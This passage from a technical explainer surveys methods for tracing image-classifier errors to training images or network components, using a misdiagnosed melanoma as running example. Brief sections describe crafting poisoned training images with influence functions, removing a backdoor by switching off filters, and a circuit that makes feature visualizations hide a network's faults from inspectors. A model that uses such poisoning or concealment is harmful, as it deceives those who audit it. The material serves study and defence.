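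The reply explains why the estimates disagree with retraining and gives them a clear meaning, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to delete images and retrain. The formula describes a network that stays close to the one she already has, but a retrained network starts from scratch and can learn the same shortcut from other images.

### Predicting the effect of removing many images

Because the effect of one image is so small, later evaluations remove large groups. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) works as follows:

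1. Draw many random subsets of the training images, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of them.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for the test image.
3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the images in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, and average it over many test images.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks all the subsets correctly, and random scores give about 0.

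This test suggests an obvious method. *Datamodels* (2022) trains networks on thousands of random subsets and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of included images. The regression coefficients are the attribution scores. On CIFAR-10, the regression's predictions for new subsets matched the average outputs of retrained networks almost perfectly. The effects of training images on a deep network therefore nearly add up, which is surprising. But the method requires a lot of computation. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 networks for their own CIFAR-10 version.

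TRAK aims for similar accuracy with far fewer networks:

1. Train $M$ networks, each on a random subset of the training images.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with respect to the parameters, where $p$ is the probability of the image's label. Near its trained parameters, the network behaves roughly like a logistic regression with these gradients as inputs.
3. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to $k$, which was 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, and the method needs little else.
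4. Compute the scores of all the training images at once, using a known formula for logistic regression.
5. Average over the networks and, in tasks with many classes, set small scores to zero.

For one network, the formula in the fourth step is

$$\tau = \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q,$$

where $\phi$ is the test image's shortened gradient, the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the training images, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with $1 - p$ for each training image. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ does the work of the Hessian but has only $k$ rows and columns. The factor $1 - p$ gives a low score to images that the network already classifies with near certainty.

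Park and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of photographs, using a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The times are for one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10: networks | Minutes | LDS | ImageNet: networks | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |
| TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
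| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |

Influence functions took the equivalent of two weeks of computation on CIFAR-10, and their predictions were almost uninformative. This may be partly because Park and colleagues could apply them only to the last layer, since the calculation failed or ran out of memory with more layers. TracIn was barely better, and in the CLIP experiment, removing the 400 training examples it scored highest had no significant effect.

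TRAK is clearly the best of the four for the compute it uses, but its rank correlation of 0.271 is still weak, corresponding to about 7% of the variation in the ranks. An operator can expect the top images in a TRAK list to matter more than random ones, as they did for CLIP, but can't rely much on whether an image ranked third or thirtieth.

Training 20 networks separately may be too much for a clinic, but several of them can be checkpoints from the same training run. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs, compared with 0.355 with networks from 100 separate runs.

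### Attributing one particular model

Two networks trained on the same images can classify the melanoma differently because they started from different random weights or received the images in a different order. Such a difference can't be traced to any training image. TRAK averages these differences out, so its scores describe what the training procedure usually produces, which may differ from what the clinic's network does.

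Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix all the random choices instead. The network's output is then an exact function $f(w)$ of the weights $w_i$ given to the training images. An image has a weight of 1 when the training data include it and 0 when they don't. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every weight and predicts

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

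MAGIC computes the derivatives by working backwards through the whole training process, much as backpropagation works backwards through the layers of a network. It starts with the gradient of the test image's loss at the final parameters. At each earlier step, it restores that step's parameters and images, records how each image's weight affected the update, and passes the gradient back to the step before. This doesn't require a Hessian or the assumption that training has converged.

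When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's predictions for a ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.96, while the best existing method reached about 0.25. MAGIC also got the size of the changes right, while TRAK and EK-FAC, a faster approximation of the influence function, were off by orders of magnitude.

The comparison favours MAGIC, because only MAGIC is given the seed. The other methods predict the average over many seeds, so random differences between networks lower their scores. Still, the operator's question is about her own network, and MAGIC's answer is almost exact when few images change. The LDS falls as the removed share rises towards 20%, because the formula is a straight-line approximation around the full dataset. The test also removed images at random. Removing the highest-scoring 1% would change the network more, and the predictions might be less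 accurate.

For each prediction it traces, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once, so tracing 200 mistakes would take the equivalent of 600 to 1,000 training runs. TRAK's computation barely depends on the number of predictions, so MAGIC is suited to investigating a few serious errors. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that a small change in the image weights changes the derivatives only a little. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train normally for the first few hundred steps and trace only the later steps, but then MAGIC can't account for what the network learned in the early ones.

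Researchers are still looking for alternatives that need less computation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian in a different way, but it still assumes, like the older methods, that the effects of training images add up.

Before using any of these methods, an operator could retrain her network a few times with different random seeds. If four of five new networks classify the melanoma correctly, the error depends heavily on chance, and removing training images may not be the best remedy.

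### Mislabelled and poisoned images

The same scores can help to clean a dataset even when there is no wrong prediction to trace. An image's self-influence is the effect that training on it has on the network's loss for that same image. A mislabelled image usually has a high self-influence, because the other images train the network to predict the true label and only the image itself supports the wrong one.

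Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the incorrect label that a trained network scored highest, which lowered a ResNet-56's accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. Then they ranked all 50,000 images by self-influence. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% from influence functions and from one other method each contained less than half. A person checking TracIn's top 10,000 images would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random 10,000.

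TracIn's success here doesn't contradict its low LDS, because self-influence is a much simpler quantity. With $z$ in both places, TracIn's formula becomes a sum of squared gradient lengths. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer, where (apart from the bias terms) the squared length is

$$\lVert p - y \rVert^2 \cdot \lVert \psi \rVert^2.$$

Here, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the given label and zeros elsewhere, and $\psi$ holds the image's features. For two classes, the first factor is 0.02 when the network gives the image's label a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when that probability is 0.1. So the ranking mostly shows which labels the network gave a low probability during training. Earlier checkpoints are useful because the final network had memorised most of the wrong labels and fitted 99.6% of the training set.

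A simpler ranking by average training loss over the same checkpoints might therefore do about as well, but the comparison didn't include it. In a similar test on spam emails, Koh and Liang found more of the wrong labels with influence functions than by checking the emails with the highest loss, but they used only the final model's loss. The mislabelled tigers and butterflies among PCX's prototypes might be harder to find by self-influence, because training on images that share an error helps the model fit the others.

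Poisoned images are training images that an attacker has altered to cause a chosen mistake. Koh and Liang used influence functions to make such images. They differentiated the influence with respect to a training image's pixels to find the changes that would raise the loss on a chosen test image. They attacked a dog-or-fish classifier in which only the last layer was trained, on 1,800 images. Invisibly altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of 591 test images (57%). Altering ten was enough for all but one.

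An influence score should be good at finding this kind of poison, because the attack works by giving one image a large influence on one prediction. Koh and Liang did not test this. The altered images also moved far in the network's feature space, so a simple outlier detector might find them too. For networks trained in full, the low LDS values are a reason for more caution. *TRAK* cites earlier work that used data attribution to detect poisoned data, but its own comparisons don't measure detection.

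### When thousands of images share the blame

Tracing works best when a few images cause the error. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with hospital records instead of images. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving three who had returned to hospital and one who had not. A linear model trained on this dataset wrongly predicted that many other children would return. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Looking at the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

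The coloured patches are much harder to trace. Thousands of benign ISIC images contain one, so removing any single image would change almost nothing, since the model would learn the same shortcut from the others. Garima and colleagues make this point about near copies, and they see it as an advantage of TracIn that it credits an image for its effect at each training step rather than for what would change without it. But even TracIn would spread the credit over thousands of images, and the highest-ranked ones might look unremarkable.

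An operator who suspects the patches could check whether they appear in the list more often than they would by chance. Patches appear in 46% of the benign images, so 100 benign images chosen at random would include about 46 with a patch, give or take 5. If 80 of the 100 strongest benign proponents of the wrong label have one, chance is a very unlikely explanation. She should also run the same count for a few melanomas without a patch that the network got wrong. If their proponents have just as many patches, the patches may produce large gradients whatever the test image shows.

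A list of training images doesn't show which part of each image mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines both kinds of attribution to map which features of the training images affected a given test prediction. For the melanoma, such a map might highlight the patches but not the benign lesions. The method recovers the right feature in a simplified case that can be analyzed exactly. Any error in the influence estimate carries over to the maps, so the operator would still need to confirm the result by retraining.

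Identifying the images doesn't determine how to repair the model. Relabelling them would be wrong because the lesions beside the patches are benign. Removing every image with a patch would discard about two fifths of the collection, far more than the 1% for which MAGIC's estimates are nearly exact. Adding images of melanomas with patches to the training set would avoid both problems.

### What the operator must have kept

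All these methods need the images and labels that the network was trained on. A clinic that bought its classifier may have only the final weights, in which case it can't trace a wrong prediction without the supplier's help. The table shows what else each method needs.

| Method | Needed besides the training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | final weights | many Hessian products for each prediction |
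| TracIn | several checkpoints and their learning rates | one gradient per training image and checkpoint |
| TRAK | code and settings to train similar networks | training several networks |
| MAGIC | starting weights, random seeds, image order and exact settings | three to five training runs for each prediction |

The seeds also determine random crops and colour changes, which can cause the error, as when cropping cut the helmets out of the "pickelhaube" photographs. Checkpoints are easy to save during training, but recovering them afterwards requires repeating the run exactly.

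An operator should also keep the misclassified image and the true diagnosis once a biopsy has established it. The missing children and the wrong CIFAR-10 labels were errors that researchers had introduced deliberately, so they knew what the methods should find. The microphone was a real mistake, but its cause is unproven without retraining. To establish the cause of a failure in a deployed model, investigators would have to change the suspected images, retrain with several seeds and show that the error disappears more often than after the same change to randomly chosen images.

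## Tracing a wrong prediction to parts of the network

A clinic that has only the final weights of its classifier can still try to trace a misdiagnosed melanoma to parts of the network. Component attribution estimates how much each part contributed to the prediction. If a few parts account for the effect of the coloured patches, the clinic might be able to switch those parts off without retraining.

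A component is any part of the network she chooses to score as a unit. In a convolutional network, this is usually a filter, the set of weights that produces one channel. In a transformer, which cuts the image into patches, it could be an attention head, which gathers information from the patches it weights most. It could also be a single neuron or a direction in the activations learned by another method. The choice affects how many scores she gets. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) count 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, they score each row of the weight matrices in its blocks separately, which gives 82,944 components.

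A researcher can score a component by passing relevance back to it from the output, which takes about one backward pass. She can also switch components off and measure how the output changes. This takes many runs of the network but directly tests what happens without them.

### Passing relevance back through chosen filters

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, is the method that L-CRP adapts to segmenters. It runs LRP but lets relevance through only the components that the operator selects:

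$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{s_j}\, m_j\, r_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a selected neuron and 0 for the others in its layer. In layers where she selects nothing, every $m_j$ is 1. The result is an attribution map for one filter, and the sum of the map is that filter's contribution to the logit.

The map shows which part of the image a filter used, but not what the filter responds to. CRP therefore also collects the images for which the filter was most relevant to a given class, which can differ from the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters in a VGG16 network that all responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons counted as evidence for the correct class, and one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, these roles were almost reversed.

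Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to investigate a watermark on a picture of a safe. They ranked the filters by their relevance in the watermarked area and switched off the top 20 one after another. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. One of these filters, number 361, also responded to similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so switching it off for every image could damage valid predictions. They suggest correcting only the affected classes.

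People seem able to use these explanations. In an online experiment with 25 participants per method, people judged whether a black border around an image had influenced the prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and participants using Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. But the participants knew which artifact to look for, and they rated CRP the least clear of the five methods.

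### Switching off random sets of components

COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, estimates a component's effect by experiment. It explains the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. A negative margin means that the prediction is wrong, so the operator has to know the true diagnosis. COAR then works as follows:

1. Set the weights of a random subset of components to zero. For the ResNet-50, each subset contained 5% of the filters.
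2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the margin.
3. Repeat this many times, which for the ResNet-50 meant 100,000 runs per image.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components that were on:

$$\hat f = b + \sum_i w_i k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is 1 if component $i$ was on and 0 if it was off. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much the margin falls when component $i$ is switched off. This is the same idea as in datamodels, which fit a regression to subsets of training images.

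Suppose a network with three components has classified a melanoma beside a coloured patch as benign. Component A responds to the lesion's irregular edge, B to the patch's colour and C to the patch's outline. The table shows the margin for "malignant" in five runs of two possible networks. In the additive network, each component has a fixed effect. In the redundant network, either B or C alone lowers the margin by 3, and the two together also lower it by 3.

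| Switched off | Additive network | Redundant network | Linear fit to the redundant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | −1.75 |
| A | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

For the additive network, the regression finds weights of 2 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, with $b = 0$, and these reproduce all five runs exactly. No set of weights can do this for the redundant network. The best fit gives 1.25 for A and −1.5 each for B and C. It wrongly predicts that switching off B alone would raise the margin by 1.5, when this changes nothing. The interaction also distorts the weight of A, whose true effect is 2.

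The regression still leads the operator to the right pair of components, B and C. If she switched off one component at a time, B and C would both score zero and she would find no cause for the error. The regression gives both a negative weight because they were both off in one of its runs. She can then switch both off, run the network again and see the margin rise to 2.

This may be why COAR did better than switching off single components in a real network. Shah and colleagues switched off new random sets of filters in the ResNet-50 and compared the resulting margins with COAR's predictions. The average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions from the effects of single filters. They also tested two methods based on Integrated Gradients, which did poorly on all three networks. They did not test LRP, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate CRP's scores are.

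A correlation of 0.65 means the fit explains about 42% of the variation, so it probably misses many interactions. The fit's predictions also get worse when more components are turned off than in the runs used for the fit. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of components turned off rose from 10% to 15%.

Shah and colleagues also warn that setting a component's weights to zero is not the same as removing it. The later layers receive activations unlike any in training, just as a classifier in the deletion test receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. COAR's scores therefore predict how the network responds to this specific change in its weights.

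### Repairs that switch off a few components

To repair a network, Shah and colleagues compute COAR's weights for a set of target images $T$, such as melanomas beside patches, and a set of reference images $R$. They then give each component the score

$$t_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of its weight over the images in a set. A strongly negative score means that the component lowers the margin on the target images much more than on the others. The method, COAR-Edit, switches off the components with the most negative scores. The table shows four of the repairs, with accuracies in percent.

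| Problem | Components switched off | Accuracy on the target images | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 | 64 → 83 | no loss in average accuracy |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 | 47 → 85 | test accuracy falls by 5%, from 96% |
| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 | 25 | 37 → 84 | changes by no more than 1% |
| Misleading text in photographs, CLIP | 300 | 51 → 89 | none |

These improvements are large for edits that affect about 1% of the components or fewer. The edits also needed few examples: 20 training images from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, ten pairs of images with and without the trigger for the backdoor, and 15 pairs for the misleading text. The edit for misleading text used photographs with digitally added words, but it also raised accuracy on photographs of real written labels from 54% to 86%.

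The CelebA repair is less attractive for an operator who cares about the total number of errors. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84% to 90%, but the test set contains far more images from the groups on which the network already did well. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 5% from 96%, so the edited network makes more than twice as many errors there. A clinic might accept this if the network caught more melanomas and the new errors were harmless moles sent for a second look, but not if it missed more melanomas in order to send fewer harmless moles.

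Shah and colleagues also corrected single errors. A ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and switching off three filters corrected the label. They report that separate edits like this could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, with a median loss of accuracy of at most 0.2%. The set has 50,000 images, so a loss of 0.2 percentage points would add about 100 errors to correct one. The edit is more useful for finding the cause of an error. The pictures whose margins changed most when the three filters were off also showed pen-like objects, and an operator could check whether the network tends to misread those.

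Finding the components behind a behaviour may not help to change it. Hase and colleagues found that locating a stored fact in a language model did not help to edit it. Shah and colleagues cite this work but regard their own repairs as evidence that locating components does help. Results in vision models also vary. *SemanticLens* switched off 40 neurons that responded to artifacts in a skin-lesion model, but red skin still lowered the model's accuracy considerably. It chose those neurons for what they responded to, whereas COAR-Edit chooses components for their measured effect on the prediction. That might explain the different results, but the networks and tests also differed.

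### Splitting CLIP's representation by attention head

For CLIP, an operator can calculate some component scores exactly instead of fitting a regression. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua". The phrase with the highest similarity gives the label. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that a vision transformer builds this list by addition:

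$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \text{contributions of the other parts},$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from image patch $i$. Summing over the patches gives the contribution of one head. Since this contribution has the same format as CLIP's representation of a phrase, its dot product with the phrase shows how much the head favours that label.

The sum contains only direct contributions. If an early layer detects water and a later head passes that information on, the sum attributes the whole contribution to the later head. In the ViT-L version of CLIP, nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

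Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 image descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, to find out what each head does. Their algorithm picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in a head's output across images, removes that direction and repeats the search. A simplified model using 60 descriptions per head classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% for the original. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, shapes, letters, places or numbers of objects.

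They then read the descriptions, picked out the heads that specialise in locations, and replaced each head's direct contribution with its average over many images. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. The next table shows the accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, in percent.

| CLIP model | Unedited | Random heads | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
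| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

In the control, random heads produced 10 of the 25 points gained on ViT-L and more than half the gain on ViT-B. The control used the best of five attempts, which makes it hard to beat, so the location heads probably do carry information about the background. But on ViT-H, the largest model, accuracy on the worst group stayed below the 50% that guessing would give. This repair needs only a person who knows that the background is misleading, whereas COAR-Edit needs images from the affected groups.

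Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no single clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) attributes this to CLIP having few heads relative to the number of concepts it learns, so it splits the representation further, into pairs of one neuron and one head. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the method to other vision transformers, some of which use forms of attention that the original calculation can't handle.

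### Searching a network by description

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses CLIP to describe the neurons of other networks. For each neuron $k$, it collects a set $E_k$ of images that activate the neuron strongly and crops them to the relevant part. It then averages CLIP's representations $F(x)$ of the crops:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x).$$

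On ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average. An operator can type "coloured patch" to find the neurons whose averages are most similar to CLIP's representation of that phrase, then use CRP scores to see which of these neurons contributed to the wrong prediction.

SemanticLens can also audit the whole network against a list of valid concepts, such as an irregular border, and a list of spurious ones. It labels neurons that match neither list as unexpected. This is an advantage over TCAV, which can only test concepts that someone has thought of. But the descriptions depend on how CLIP interprets a few dozen crops. If CLIP can't distinguish two concepts, such as two kinds of skin lesion, it may give the same label to neurons with different roles.

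### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It is meant to replace neurons that respond to several unrelated things with cleaner components. Colin and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of six vision transformers on the ImageNet training images. For five of the six, the list had 7,680 directions, ten times the number of activations, and the autoencoder used 38 of them for each image patch.

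An operator could treat each direction as a component and score it with gradient times input. Colin and colleagues chose the features for their study this way, taking the three most important for each of 559 images. They tested whether people understand these features, but did not test whether switching one off corrects a prediction.

Lee and colleagues doubt that such directions are stable enough for repairs. Their evidence comes from language models, where the directions depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one case, an autoencoder trained on chats learned a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A clinic might have a similar problem, because an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs may have no separate direction for coloured patches.

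### Wrong labels and misleading pictures

The study by Colin and colleagues also shows how easily people misread a component. Its 377 participants, native English speakers recruited online, clicked where they expected a feature to respond or described the feature in words. They saw photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic picture that activates the feature strongly. In the table, a click score of 50 corresponds to guessing, agreement measures how similar people's descriptions were, and confidence runs from 1 to 5.

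| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose models, known as foundation models, do worse than ViT-B on both agreement and clicks, and DINOv2 does worst on both. Features that respond to a small area of the image were easier to understand, which may be why DINOv3 did better than DINOv2. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six networks. The click score also relies on heatmaps to define the right answer, but the networks' order stayed broadly the same with a different attribution method.

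Synthetic pictures like those in the study, known as feature visualizations, can be misleading. Software makes them by changing random noise until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) gave a network a small circuit that checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture. One unit in this network still responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut because the circuit connects it to a different unit when the input is synthetic. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer look nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

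A supplier could use such a circuit to hide a fault from a clinic that inspects the network. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody had manipulated process feature visualizations along largely different paths from photographs, so the visualizations may show little about how a unit handles real images. CRP and SemanticLens avoid this particular problem by using real images as examples.

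An intervention can show that parts of a network matter to a prediction without relying on labels or pictures. If switching off 25 filters stops a backdoor from working, those filters matter to the backdoor. An intervention can also test a label. If the location heads in CLIP represent location, removing them should reduce errors caused by misleading backgrounds more than removing random heads does, and on ViT-L it clearly did.

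Lee and colleagues also point out that one feature may affect several behaviours, that different features may appear to cause the same behaviour, and that the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. A successful repair on one set of images therefore doesn't prove that the operator has found the only cause, or that the repair will work in another clinic. She should test the edited network on melanomas and benign lesions, with and without patches, and on images from a different source. She should also compare it with networks in which she has switched off the same number of filters chosen at random.

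Labels and example images are still useful here, even if they are sometimes wrong. If switching off filter 361 stopped the network from recognising pumas, its average accuracy over all ImageNet classes would barely change. But someone who had seen whiskers in the filter's example images would know to check pumas separately.
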